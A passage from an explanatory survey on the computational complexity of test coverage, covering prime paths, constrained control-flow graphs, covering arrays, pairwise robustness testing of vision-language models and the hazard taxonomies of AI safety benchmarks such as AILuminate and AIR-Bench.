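Branch coverage is easy because when two paths pass through the same point, the first part of one followed by the second part of the other is also a path. The algorithm therefore only has to work out how many runs use each edge, not which run goes where. Tests in a set cover problem can't always be recombined this way. A pool with one test for items 1 and 2 and another for items 3 and 4 need not contain a test for items 1 and 4. If the tester must choose from a fixed list of recorded runs, the recombined paths may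 be missing from the list, and the problem is again as hard as set cover.

### Covering longer stretches of a path

Branch coverage can miss a bug that appears only when a run takes a particular combination of branches. *Prime Path Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (Kvalsvik, 2025) gives an example from the computer scientist John Regehr. A program reads a number a. If a is greater than 10, the program erases a stored memory address, and if a is less than 20, it then tries to read from that address. The inputs 5 and 25 together cover every branch without causing an error. The bug appears only for inputs from 11 to 19, which make both conditions true.

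Prime path coverage requires a test for this combination. A simple path visits no point twice, except that it may end where it began. A prime path is a simple path that is not part of a longer simple path. To cover every prime path, a suite must include runs that skip each loop, go round it, and go round it more than once. The GNU Compiler Collection (GCC), a widely used set of free compilers, has been able to measure prime path coverage since version 15.

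Dwarakanath and Jankiti extend the flow method to prime paths by building a second graph, in which each point stands for one prime path. An arrow joins two points if a run can cover the first prime path and then the second without covering another in between. The algorithm merges any cycles in this graph and finds the smallest flow that sends at least one run through every point. Exchanging routes still works because once a run has covered a prime path, its earlier route does not affect what it can cover next.

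An earlier flow method, from Ntafos and Hakimi's *On Path Cover Problems in Digraphs and Applications to Program Testing* (1979), could give the wrong answer because it merged cycles in the program's graph. Dwarakanath and Jankiti show this with a graph of three points in a row, 1, 2 and 3, where point 2 also has an arrow to itself. The prime paths are 1-2-3 and 2-2. Covering both takes two runs, because a run that repeats point 2 never goes straight from 1 to 2 to 3. Merging the cycle makes the single run 1-2-2-3 seem to be enough.

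They tested their method on 18 graphs of open-source software. It needed 73% fewer runs on average than a simple method that extends prime paths into full runs without trying to minimise their number, although the runs' total length was about 9% greater. On the largest graph, which had 1,844 prime paths, the number of runs fell from 885 to 102, but the computation took almost 28 minutes instead of two seconds. Nearly all of that time was spent building and converting graphs, and finding the smallest flow took less than a tenth of a second.

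The number of prime paths can be a bigger problem than minimisation. In the program with two successive if–else statements, all four paths are prime, so the smallest suite has four runs instead of two. With n such statements, the smallest suite has 2ⁿ runs. The minimum is easy to find here because every path is necessary, but no algorithm can write out 2ⁿ runs quickly. The flow method's running time is polynomial in the size of the graph of prime paths, which can be exponentially larger than the program. By default, GCC gives up on a function when its count of paths passes 250,000, and 18 successive if–else statements have 262,144. Kvalsvik considers the limit acceptable because testers are unlikely to want to write that many tests.

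Ruszil, Roman and Polański (2026), in *Efficient Prime Paths Generation*, give an algorithm that outputs prime paths one at a time, so a program need not store them all. They also prove that one natural approach, listing the prime paths that begin at a chosen point and are not cycles, cannot guarantee a polynomial wait before each path unless P = NP. Such a path must pass through every point that has an arrow into the chosen one, because otherwise it could be extended backwards, and finding a path that visits a required set of points without repeating any is hard in general.

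### Rules about what one run may do

A control-flow graph usually contains paths that no input can follow. In Regehr's program, the path where both conditions are false would need a number that is both at most 10 and at least 20, so no test suite can cover all four of the program's prime paths.

Impossible paths can also make the flow method's answer too small. Suppose a program reads a number x and has three if–else statements in a row, testing whether x is 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The flow method gives an answer of two runs, since one run might take all three true branches and the other all three false ones. But x can have only one value per run, so each true branch needs its own run and the true minimum is three. With n such statements the minimum is n, while the flow method still gives two. Exchanging routes no longer works, because a run that has taken one true branch cannot switch to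 a route that takes another.

Researchers call two points in a program an impossible pair if no single run may visit both. Gabow, Maheshwari and Osterweil (1976), in *On Two Problems in the Generation of Program Test Paths*, studied how to find a path that avoids these pairs. Finding even one such path is NP-hard, including in programs built only from if–else statements. Ntafos and Gonzalez then showed that minimising the number of runs remains hard even when some permitted suite is known to cover everything.

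Their proof uses graph colouring, as Pachl and Zaks's proof for minimum test suites does. Each point of the network to be coloured becomes an if–else statement, and the statements run one after another. If two points are linked, no run may take the true branches of both their statements, so the points whose true branches a run takes can all share a colour. Three runs can cover every branch exactly when three colours are enough for the network. Deciding whether three colours are enough is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP).

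Ruszil, Polański and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Edge Coverage Problem for Constrained Control Flow Graphs*, study rules about the order in which a run visits two points. In one example, a company's procurement process, a compliance audit must never follow the signing of a contract, and approval must always follow negotiation. They ask whether some set of runs, however large, covers every edge and obeys all the rules when the rules are all of the same type, but not how small that set can be.

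| Type of rule for points x and y | Does an adequate suite exist? |
|---|---|
| At least one run visits x before y | Polynomial |
| No run visits x before y | NP-complete |
| At most one run visits x before y | NP-complete |
| Exactly one run visits x before y, with x only once before y and y only once after x | NP-complete |
| Every run that visits x visits y later | NP-complete |

The NP-completeness results hold even for graphs without loops. The "at least one run" rule is easy to handle because extra runs can't violate it. The algorithm covers the edges as usual, then for each rule adds one run that goes from the start through x and then y to the finish. If no path leads from x to y, no suite can satisfy the rule.

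However, minimising the number of runs under the same kind of rule is hard. Ntafos and Hakimi proved that finding the fewest runs that cover a list of required pairs is NP-hard, and Ntafos and Gonzalez report that it remains so even for programs built only from if–else statements. The task is still easy in graphs without loops if a run must go through a fixed stretch of path, such as a prime path. But a required pair allows any route between x and y, so whether a run has covered the pair when it reaches y depends on whether it visited x, possibly long before.

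### Why forbidden orderings are hard

Ruszil and colleagues show that forbidden orderings make the problem NP-complete by reducing 3-SAT to it. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p is true, q is false or r is true", each of which is true if at least one of its three options holds. They turn each clause into a fork with three branches, one for each option, and connect the forks in a chain. The rules forbid a run from taking a "p is true" branch in one fork and a "p is false" branch in another. A run along the whole chain that obeys these rules therefore gives truth values that make the formula true.

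To cover every edge, at least one run must follow the whole chain. The main entrance leads to the first fork, and main connections lead from each fork to the next. Each fork also has two side entrances and two side exits, but the rules forbid a run from mixing side connections with main ones. Some run must use the main entrance, since that edge must be covered too, and that run must then go through every fork.

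If the formula can be true, one run follows the chain and takes the matching branch at each fork. Two more runs per fork use the side entrances and exits to cover its other two branches. For n clauses, these 2n + 1 runs cover every edge. If the formula can't be true, no permitted run uses the main entrance, so no adequate suite exists.

This proof needs a change for "at most one run" rules, because each rule still allows one run to contain its contradictory pair of choices. Ruszil and colleagues give the graph more entrances than there are rules. Each entrance needs its own run, so there are more runs than rules, and at least one run contains no contradictory pair. That run gives an assignment that makes the formula true. The same graph works for "exactly one run" rules.

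Deciding whether an adequate suite exists is much easier when there are only a few forbidden orderings. If there are k of them, they involve at most 2k points. The algorithm of Ruszil and colleagues goes through every choice of which of these points a run visits and every order in which it could make its last visits to them. It discards any order that breaks a rule. For each remaining order and each edge, it tries to build a run that follows the order and uses the edge. It builds the run one leg at a time, temporarily removing any points that would break a rule if the run visited them at that stage. Finding each leg is an ordinary route search because runs may revisit points. An adequate suite exists if the algorithm finds a run for every edge.

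This makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable in the number of forbidden orderings. With three forbidden orderings, there are at most 1,957 orders to try; with five, there can be almost ten million. The size of the program adds only a polynomial factor to the running time. Ruszil and colleagues suspect that a similar method would work for rules that require y to follow x in every run. They think the "at most one run" and "exactly one run" rules would need a different approach, and they leave open whether one exists.

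### Systems that cannot always start again

Some systems, such as a server or a machine's controller, keep responding to inputs instead of finishing. A test of such a system is one long sequence of inputs, and an early choice may make part of the system unreachable. In *The Complexity of Coverage*, Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Majumdar (2008) represent the system as a graph of states and label each state with the items it covers. They ask whether a single path of any length can cover at least m different labels.

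The question is easy if each state has its own label. An algorithm can group the states that can reach one another, then find the route through these groups that covers the most states. Chatterjee and colleagues link this case to the Chinese postman problem, the problem of finding the shortest round trip that uses every street at least once. That problem also has fast algorithms, but it involves covering edges (the streets) rather than states. Deciding whether a path can visit every state within a given number of steps is NP-complete.

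Testers can use the postman problem to cover every sequence of k successive edges, but the running time grows as the number of points to the power 3k, according to Beyazıt and Demeyer in *An experimental analysis of a near-optimal graph-based test generation algorithm*. With 100 points, that means on the order of a million steps for single edges and a trillion for pairs.

Chatterjee and colleagues' question becomes NP-complete when several states can share a label. Their proof represents each variable in a logical formula with two routes, one for true and one for false. Each route passes through states labelled with the clauses made true by that value. The path must take one route per variable and can't go back, so it can cover every label only if some assignment of values makes every clause true.

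If the system can always return to its initial state, the path can go back, take the other corridor too, and eventually visit every reachable state, so counting the labels on those states is enough. Counting them is fast, but it doesn't show how many times the tester would have to restart the system. Ntafos and Gonzalez studied the fewest runs needed to visit at least one point from each of several groups, which is the same as covering every label at least once. They proved that this problem is NP-complete even when the graph is a tree. In a tree, each run ends at a different leaf, and the groups can be arranged so that finding the fewest runs solves vertex cover, the previous section's problem of choosing the fewest points that touch every link.

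Real systems may also behave unpredictably, for example when two messages can arrive in either order. Chatterjee and colleagues treat this as a game in which the tester chooses some steps and the system chooses others. The tester wants to cover at least m labels whatever the system does. The table gives the difficulty of each version when states can share labels.

| Who chooses the steps | Can the tester always reset? | No step limit | With a step limit |
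|---|---|---|---|
| Tester only | No | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Tester only | Yes | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Tester and system | No | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Tester and system | Yes | coNP-complete | NP-hard and coNP-hard |

PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and theorists believe that the hardest problems in PSPACE, called PSPACE-complete, are harder than any in NP. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has evidence that is quick to check. Here the evidence is a set of states that has fewer than m labels and in which the system can trap the tester.

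Resetting no longer makes the problem easy, because the system can keep making unhelpful choices. Suppose the tester can pick links in a network as many times as they like, and the system reveals one end of the link each time. The system can reveal only points from a smallest vertex cover, which is a smallest set of points that includes an end of every link. It can't reveal fewer points if the tester picks every link, because the revealed points then form a vertex cover. Working out how many points the tester can guarantee to see is therefore as hard as finding the size of the smallest vertex cover. The tools that an AI agent calls can be unpredictable in the same way, which matters for the agent workflows in a later section.

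All these versions are easier to solve when there are few labels. Chatterjee and colleagues' algorithm for the game runs in time linear in the size of the graph but exponential in the number of labels, because it records which labels the path has already covered.

### Branches that no input can reach

The results above assume that the tester knows which paths the program can follow, or has a complete list of rules that exclude the others. For real code, working out which paths are possible can be harder than finding the smallest suite. *An Applicable Family of Data Flow Testing Criteria* (Frankl and Weyuker, 1988) gives the example of a loop that always repeats five times. The control-flow graph has a path for every possible number of repetitions, but the program can follow only paths with exactly five.

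As the first section mentioned, no algorithm can recognise dead code in every program, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer that question for every program. Given any program Q, one can write a new program that ignores its input, runs Q and then reaches a new branch. That branch is dead exactly when Q never finishes, so an algorithm that recognised dead code in every program could also determine whether Q finishes.

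This proof assumes that programs can use unlimited memory. If a program has a fixed amount of memory, an algorithm could in principle work through all its possible states, but there may be far too many to check. Deciding whether a branch is reachable can be hard even in a program with no loops. If the program's only if statement tests a logical formula, an input reaches the true branch only by satisfying the formula, so deciding whether any input does can be as hard as 3-SAT.

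Frankl and Weyuker's solution is to require coverage only of items that some input can exercise. Testers may then be unable to tell whether they have finished, for the reason given in the first section.

A competition can still compare test generators without knowing which branches are reachable. *Advances in Automatic Software Testing* (Beyer, 2025) reports that Test-Comp, an annual competition for test generators, evaluated 20 of them on 11,226 tasks in its 2025 edition. In the branch coverage tasks, the goal is to produce a suite that covers as many branches as possible, but it doesn't have to cover them all.

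## Testing every pair of settings, in software and in AI models

Branch coverage requires access to a program's code. A tester who can only run the program can list the settings that might affect it, such as the operating system or the browser, and test combinations of them. Trying every combination is rarely possible, because ten on/off settings allow 1,024 combinations and each extra one doubles that number. But many bugs appear whenever one or two settings have particular values, whatever the others are. Testers therefore often aim to cover every pair of settings, so that for any two settings, each combination of their values appears in at least one test.

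A covering array is a table in which each row is a test and each column is a setting. In an array of strength t, every combination of values for any t settings appears in at least one row. Pairwise testing uses arrays of strength 2.

*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system with a choice of three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases. That makes 36 combinations, but two are impossible because one browser needs a particular kind of network when it runs on Linux. Nine of the other 34 are enough to cover every pair of settings. No smaller suite could do so, because three operating systems and three browsers make nine pairs, and each test includes only one of them.

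Testing every pair of settings is a set cover problem in which the items to cover are combinations of values for two settings. With four on/off settings, there are six pairs and four combinations for each pair, so there are 24 items. Each of the 16 possible tests covers six items. Four tests could cover all 24 only if no two covered the same item, but some always overlap, so the minimum is five. As with paths through a program, the possible tests follow a regular pattern, so the problem could be easier than set cover in general.

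### Six tests for ten on/off settings

For on/off settings tested in pairs, mathematicians have known the exact minimum since the early 1970s. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, illustrate it with ten settings, for which six of the 1,024 possible tests are enough. Here is one such suite, with 1 for on and 0 for off:

| Test | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 | S6 | S7 | S8 | S9 | S10 |
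|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every setting is on in test 1, so that test covers the on-on combination for every pair. Each setting is also on in two of the other five tests. There are exactly ten ways to choose two tests from five, so each of the ten settings gets a different two. For any two settings, some test therefore has the first on and the second off, and another has the reverse. At most four of tests 2 to 6 have either setting on, so both are off in at least one.

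The same construction works for any number of tests N from four upwards. One test turns everything on, and each setting is also on in ⌊N/2⌋ − 1 of the others (half of N, rounded down, minus one), with a different choice for each setting. N tests can cover every pair of k on/off settings exactly when

k ≤ C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. For N = 6, the limit is C(5, 3) = 10.

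To see why there is a limit, suppose the first test turns every setting on. We can assume this because swapping the labels "on" and "off" for a setting doesn't affect coverage. Now consider the set of later tests in which each setting is on. One setting's set can't contain another's, or no test would turn on the second setting without the first. Two settings' sets also can't together include every later test, or no test would turn both settings off. In *Covering Arrays on Graphs*, a thesis written in 2005, Meagher (2018) explains that the exact minimum number of tests follows from Sperner's theorem and the Erdős–Ko–Rado theorem, two classic results on how many sets can satisfy conditions like these.

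### Why the minimum grows so slowly

By the formula, 10 tests can cover every pair among 126 on/off settings, 14 can cover every pair among 1,716, and 24 are enough for more than a million. Kampel (2024) proves in *Combinatorial Design Theory and Applications for Software Testing* that, for any fixed strength and number of values per setting, the minimum number of tests grows only logarithmically with the number of settings.

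Suppose there are k settings, each with v possible values. A test chosen at random contains any given combination of values for t of the settings with probability 1/vᵗ. On average, it therefore covers a fraction 1/vᵗ of the combinations that earlier tests missed, so some test must cover at least that fraction. If the tester adds such a test each time, at most a fraction (1 − 1/vᵗ)ˢ of the combinations remain uncovered after s tests. There are C(k, t)·vᵗ combinations in total, so fewer than one, and hence none, remains once s exceeds vᵗ ln(C(k, t)·vᵗ). When t and v are fixed, this bound grows in proportion to log k.

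The minimum number of tests must grow at least logarithmically with the number of settings. Two settings with identical columns would always have the same value, so the tests would miss every pair of different values. Each setting therefore needs its own column, and if each setting has v possible values, N tests allow only vᴺ different columns.

The averaging argument also leads to a fast algorithm. Searching all vᵏ tests would take too long, but a program can build a good test one setting at a time. For each setting, it chooses the value that gives the highest expected number of newly covered combinations if the remaining settings are random. That expectation never falls, so the finished test covers at least as many new combinations as the average test. Bryce and Colbourn's density algorithm works this way. For fixed t and v, the resulting suite is at most a constant factor larger than the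 minimum. No fast algorithm can guarantee a constant factor for set cover in general unless P = NP.

The constant can be large, though. For ten on/off settings tested in pairs, the argument guarantees a suite of 21 tests, although six are enough. Kampel compares an exact search by Hnich and colleagues with two fast methods, the greedy and density algorithms, on small problems that test settings in groups of three or more. For 11 on/off settings tested in threes, the exact search found a suite of 12 tests in under a second, while the greedy algorithm needed 18 and the density algorithm 20. For 12 settings, the exact search ran for about four and a half minutes without finding a suite, while the fast methods found suites of 19 and 21 tests almost instantly.

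Raising the strength increases the number of tests much more than adding settings does. If each setting has v values, a suite of strength t needs at least vᵗ tests, because any t settings have that many combinations. With five values per setting, covering every pair takes at least 25 tests, and covering every group of six takes at least 15,625.

### The missing hardness proof

Many papers state that finding the smallest covering array is NP-hard. Kampel surveyed the question with Dimitris Simos in 2019 and updated the survey in his thesis, but found no proof of NP-hardness. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether N tests are enough when the strength and number of values are fixed.

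| What the suite must cover | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Every pair of on/off settings | Polynomial |
| Every group of t settings, in general | In NP, but not known to be polynomial or NP-hard |
| Only chosen groups of t on/off settings (t ≥ 2) | NP-complete |
| Every pair of values except forbidden ones | NP-complete |

The first case is easy because a program can work out N from the formula and then write down the columns one by one. Kampel shows that this takes time roughly proportional to k log k.

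In the third case, the tester knows which settings can affect one another and covers only those groups. Leaving out some groups can't increase the minimum number of tests, but it can make that minimum harder to find. In a paper on testing logic circuits, Seroussi and Bshouty proved that this problem is NP-complete. For pairs, a short argument connects the problem to graph colouring, which Pachl and Zaks used in their hardness proof.

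The required pairs form a network in which each on/off setting is a point, and two points are linked if the suite must cover that pair. Two linked settings have four combinations, so in a suite of four tests each combination must appear exactly once, and each linked setting must be on in exactly two tests. There are six ways to choose those two tests, which form three pairs of opposites. For example, being on in tests 1 and 2 is the opposite of being on in tests 3 and 4. If two linked settings have the same or opposite choices, they always agree or always differ, so the tests miss two of their combinations. Any other two choices cover all four. If each pair of opposites is a colour, four tests are enough exactly when the network can be coloured with three colours so that linked points differ, which is the NP-complete problem from the previous section.

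When the suite must cover every pair, every point is linked to every other, so three colours are enough exactly when there are at most three settings. All the hard instances leave out some pairs, so the proof doesn't apply to ordinary covering arrays.

Kampel lists several papers, including one of Kampel's own, that overlook this difference. They cite Seroussi and Bshouty as proof that finding the smallest ordinary covering array is NP-hard or NP-complete. The mistake resembles the backwards reductions in the first two sections, because ordinary covering arrays are only a special case of the problem with chosen groups.

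It's also unlikely that anyone will find a proof. A reduction has to turn every logical formula into a covering array question with the same answer, and the number of formulas grows exponentially with their length. But when t and v are fixed, covering array questions with the same number of settings differ only in the number of tests allowed, so there are very few of them. (This assumes, as Kampel does, that the input lists every group of settings to cover, so its length grows with k.) Stephen Mahaney proved in 1982 that if a problem with so few instances is NP-hard, then P = NP. So unless P = NP, the covering array problem isn't NP-hard in the sense defined in the first section, though it might still have no polynomial-time algorithm.

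Another common mistake concerns the greedy algorithm, which at each step must find the test that covers the most remaining combinations. Kampel proves that finding this test is NP-complete when the remaining combinations can be any list. The proof starts from MAX2SAT, the problem of satisfying as many two-variable clauses as possible. A clause such as "x is false or y is true" is satisfied by three of the four combinations of values, and Kampel puts those three on the list. A test can contain only one of the three, so the number of combinations it covers equals the number of clauses it satisfies.

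However, some lists can't arise while a program is building an array. If a list contains both "setting 1 off, setting 2 off" and "setting 1 off, setting 2 on", every test so far must have had setting 1 on, so the list must also contain every combination of "setting 1 off" with any third setting. According to Kampel, it is unknown how hard it is to find the best next test for the lists that do arise, although some papers report that the problem is NP-complete.

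### When some combinations are forbidden

Real systems often rule out combinations, as in the Linux browser example. For on/off settings, finding one test that avoids every forbidden pair of values is easy. Forbidding "1 off and 2 off" is the same as requiring "1 on or 2 on", and fast algorithms can solve any set of such two-part conditions. With three values per setting, even finding one permitted test is NP-complete. This again follows from graph colouring. If the values are three colours and the rules forbid linked settings from sharing a value, a permitted test is a valid colouring.

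Danziger and colleagues, and later Maltais and Moura, worked out how hard it is to cover every pair of values that isn't forbidden. With five or more values per setting, deciding whether any adequate suite exists is NP-complete. With on/off settings, that question is easy, because a program can check each required combination separately, but deciding whether N tests are enough is still NP-complete. So with on/off settings only minimising the suite is hard, unlike the case of forbidden orderings of points in a program, where it was hard to tell whether an adequate suite existed at all.

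Adding a rule can raise or lower the minimum. It rules out some tests, but it also removes a combination from the list to cover. Serra and colleagues give an example with five on/off settings, which need six tests when there are no rules. Suppose setting 4 can be on only if setting 5 is on. The minimum is still six. If setting 3 also requires setting 5, the minimum falls to five:

| Test | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
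|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No suite could be smaller, because no rules link the first four settings and the formula gives a minimum of five tests for those alone. If setting 2 also requires setting 5, test 3 is no longer allowed and the minimum returns to six.

In another of their examples, no two of three settings may be off together. Three tests are enough, each with a different setting off, although three settings without rules need four. Adding a fourth setting with no rules doubles the minimum to six, because each of the first three must be off in one test with the fourth on and in another with the fourth off, and no test can have two of the first three off. Four settings without rules need only five tests.

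To find the minimum, Serra and colleagues start with the number of tests that would be enough without rules. They use an integer program to check whether a suite of that size exists, then increase or decrease the size one test at a time. The program chooses a whole column for each setting from a list of possible columns. A more obvious integer program has a separate variable for each entry of the table, which makes it easier to write but usually slower to solve.

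Serra and colleagues tested these methods on 300 random problems with 10 to 50 on/off settings and 1 to 80 forbidden combinations, allowing 30 minutes for each. Preprocessing alone proved that 76 of the problems had no solution, including all 50 with 80 forbidden combinations. The column method solved more of the remaining problems than the obvious method did. It solved still more when they assumed that any setting without rules can be on in half the tests, or as close to half as possible. They haven't proved this assumption, but none of their results contradicted it.

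Their heuristic first decides how many tests should have each setting on, then searches for columns that match. It solved more than twice as many problems as either version of the column method, and whenever an exact method also found a solution, the heuristic's suite was the same size. It ran out of time on 13 problems. On the others, its suites were never larger than those from two standard search heuristics, and they were smaller than those from simulated annealing on 26 problems and tabu search on 9. Adding one to ten random rules usually raised the minimum suite size, while adding 20 or more sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it.

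### Combined changes to images and questions

Covering arrays suit AI models because they don't require access to a system's internals. Garn, Kampel and colleagues applied pairwise testing to language models in 2023. In a model test, a setting might be the type of change made to the input, such as blurring an image or adding typing errors to a question.

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) first ran every combination so that they could measure what suites of this kind miss. They gave four models 1,500 questions about images. They changed each image in five ways (blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast) and each question in five ways (typos, wrong keys, characters confused as if by a scanner, spacing or punctuation errors, and random capitals). Each change had four strengths, which made 20 altered versions of each image and 20 of each question. Each question had one unchanged test,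 40 tests with a single change and 400 joint tests that changed both the image and the text. The four models gave 2.6 million answers in total.

On one question, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when only the image was slightly blurred and when only the question's text contained confused characters, but it answered "Brown" when both changes were made. The model passed the unchanged test, all 40 single-change tests and all 25 joint tests in which both changes had maximum strength. It failed only four joint tests, all of which combined blur with confused characters.

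| Model | Questions passing the unchanged and single-change tests | Of these, questions failing some joint test | Questions failing another joint test after passing the 25 strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 89 (61%) | 41 of 97 (42%) |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 550 | 117 (21%) | 42 of 475 (9%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 155 (29%) | 63 of 448 (14%) |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 170 (26%) | 63 of 551 (11%) |

An average over all the joint tests would hide most of this. On questions that had passed every single-change test, the two Qwen models failed fewer than 0.6% of the joint tests, but the failures were spread over more than a quarter of those questions. Of the questions that passed 100 joint tests in which the two changes had equal strength, 7% to 8% still failed another joint test.

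Some failures could have been due to chance or grading errors, since another language model graded most of the answers. When Wan and Wang reran all the joint failures of the Qwen models, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of a matching set of passes failed. They also reviewed 71 cases in which a question counted as failing because of only one joint test. Between 57 and 63 of these were real failures, depending on how they resolved disputes about the correct answer. Grading errors and chance therefore explain only a small part of the results. The models have only 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, so the rates might be quite different for larger models.

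### How the choice of settings changes the guarantee

A tester who wants to cover "every pair" must first decide what counts as a setting. Wan and Wang's 400 joint tests could be described in at least three ways:

| Settings | Fewest tests that cover every pair | What the suite guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Two: image version (20 values) and question version (20 values) | 400 | Every joint test |
| Four: type of image change (5), its strength (4), type of text change (5), its strength (4) | 25 | Each type of image change appears with each type of text change, but perhaps at only one combination of strengths |
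| Ten: one for each type of change, with four strengths and "absent" as values | Between 25 and 176 | Every combination of an image change and a text change appears, usually along with other changes |

If there are only two settings, covering every pair of values means running every possible test. With four settings, the minimum is 25 tests, because each of the five types of image change must appear with each of the five types of text change. A 25-test suite is one-sixteenth the size of the full set of 400, but its guarantee is much weaker. Covering every combination of values for any three settings would take at least 100 tests, and covering every combination for all four would take all 400.

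A tester could use ten settings, though Wan and Wang didn't. The suite would be small and still include combinations such as strong blur with weak typing errors. The averaging argument above gives the upper limit of 176. However, many tests would apply several image changes and several text changes at once. If the model failed, the tester wouldn't know which changes were responsible, and people might not be able to answer such a garbled question either.

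Wan and Wang compared four ways of choosing 25 joint tests for each question and averaged the results over 64 different pairwise suites with four settings each. Each method's percentage is the share it found of the questions with at least one joint failure.

| Method | BLIP-2 | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 46% | 40% | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise suite | 51% | 55% | 53% | 57% |
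| Strongest changes first | 61% | 68% | 65% | 68% |
| Tests that other models often failed | 66% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

Pairwise suites did better than random choice, but even the best of the 64 found fewer failing questions than testing the strongest changes first. For three of the four models, choosing tests that the other models had often failed clearly worked best, even though Wan and Wang always evaluated this method on images they hadn't used to choose the tests. For BLIP-2, the fourth model, the method's advantage over testing the strongest changes first was too small to distinguish from chance.

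Learning which tests to choose requires results from other models, and collecting those from scratch would take 327,000 to 420,000 model calls. The method therefore makes sense mainly for a team that already has full results for earlier models and wants to test a new one.

### Whether failures come from a few settings

The evidence for pairwise testing comes from ordinary software. Qin and colleagues cite studies by Kuhn and colleagues of fault reports, which found that tests covering every pair of settings could detect more than 70% of faults, and tests covering every group of three about 90%. Another study they cite found that covering every group of six would detect nearly all faults. Qin and colleagues also experimented with 295,624 test suites for open-source programs and found that the share of value combinations a suite covered was a valid predictor of how well it detected faults.

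These figures count a fault as pairwise if two settings are enough to trigger it, whatever values the others have, so a pairwise suite is certain to find it. We can check the assumption against Wan and Wang's results. If blur and confused characters together, at any strength, always made a model fail a particular question, every pairwise suite with four settings would include a test with both changes and find the failure. The same is true of any other pair of values. But the average pairwise suite missed between 43% and 49% of the failing questions, depending on the model, so no pair of values can have been enough to cause failure every time on those questions.

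Part of the reason may be that "strength 3" doesn't mean the same thing in every test. In software testing, a setting such as Linux stays the same from test to test, but Wan and Wang generated the text changes at each strength separately. The errors at strength 4 can therefore fall on different words from those at strength 3, and a stronger change isn't always harder. Some Qwen2.5-VL questions passed the 25 strongest tests but failed others. More than half of these failed at least one test with the image change at strength 4 and the text change at strength 3. The model's answer may depend on which word contains the error, which none of the four settings records.

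Results from a few changes can still help estimate average accuracy. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) treats each type of change as a separate setting and runs a model on a whole dataset for each combination of strengths. Three types of change with six strengths each, including "absent", give 216 combinations. One has no changes, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three. The method runs the combinations with at most two changes and predicts the results for the other 125.

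If the changes acted independently, we could predict a model's accuracy under several changes by multiplying its accuracies under each one. A model that is right 90% of the time under one change, 80% under a second and 70% under a third would be right about 50% of the time under all three. Since changes often interact, Arif and colleagues instead train a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the results for one and two changes. On five image and text classification tasks, this method predicted average accuracy under three or four changes with an error below 7% and needed 60% to 80% fewer runs of the model.

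This is compatible with Wan and Wang's findings because the two studies measure different things. An average over thousands of inputs can be accurate to within a few percentage points without identifying which inputs fail. For the Qwen models, an estimate that no joint test failed would have been off by less than 0.6 percentage points but would have missed all 325 failing questions.

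## Safety benchmarks built on a fixed list of hazards

Unlike the pairs of settings in the previous section, which follow from the settings themselves, a list of hazards depends on people deciding which harms belong on it and where one category ends and the next begins. If they give each prompt exactly one category, finding the smallest suite that covers the list requires no search. But that suite is far too small to show that a model is safe, and some lists contain categories that have no tests.

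An open MLCommons working group, made up mainly of researchers and engineers, chose the hazards for the AILuminate benchmark by consensus. According to *AILuminate*, five of the twelve categories are physical hazards, such as violent crimes, and five are nonphysical, such as defamation. The other two, sexual content and specialized advice, are "contextual" because they cause harm only in some applications. A company whose product is meant to produce sexual content can leave that category out, so a suite may have fewer than twelve categories to cover.

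*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) combines the risks named in eight government regulations from the European Union, the United States and China with those in 16 policies from nine AI companies. It arranges them in a tree with four broad categories at the top, then 16, then 45, and 314 specific ones at the bottom, such as using a model to decide whether someone qualifies for a loan.

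| | AILuminate | AIR-Bench 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 12 | 314 |
| Prompts | 12,000 for practice and 12,000 for the official test, per language | 5,694 |
| Prompts per category | 1,000 in the official test | About 18 on average |
| Categories per prompt | One | One, at the lowest level |

AILuminate began in English. MLCommons added French in February 2025 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, 2025) and now also lists Chinese.

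Both benchmarks assign each prompt to a single category. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* states that a prompt cannot belong to two hazard categories. For AIR-Bench, Zeng and colleagues had language models draft prompts, each aimed at one category, and human experts then edited them.

### When each prompt has one label

When every prompt has a single label, the smallest suite that covers every category has one prompt per category, as in the first section's example. That means 12 prompts for AILuminate and 314 for AIR-Bench.

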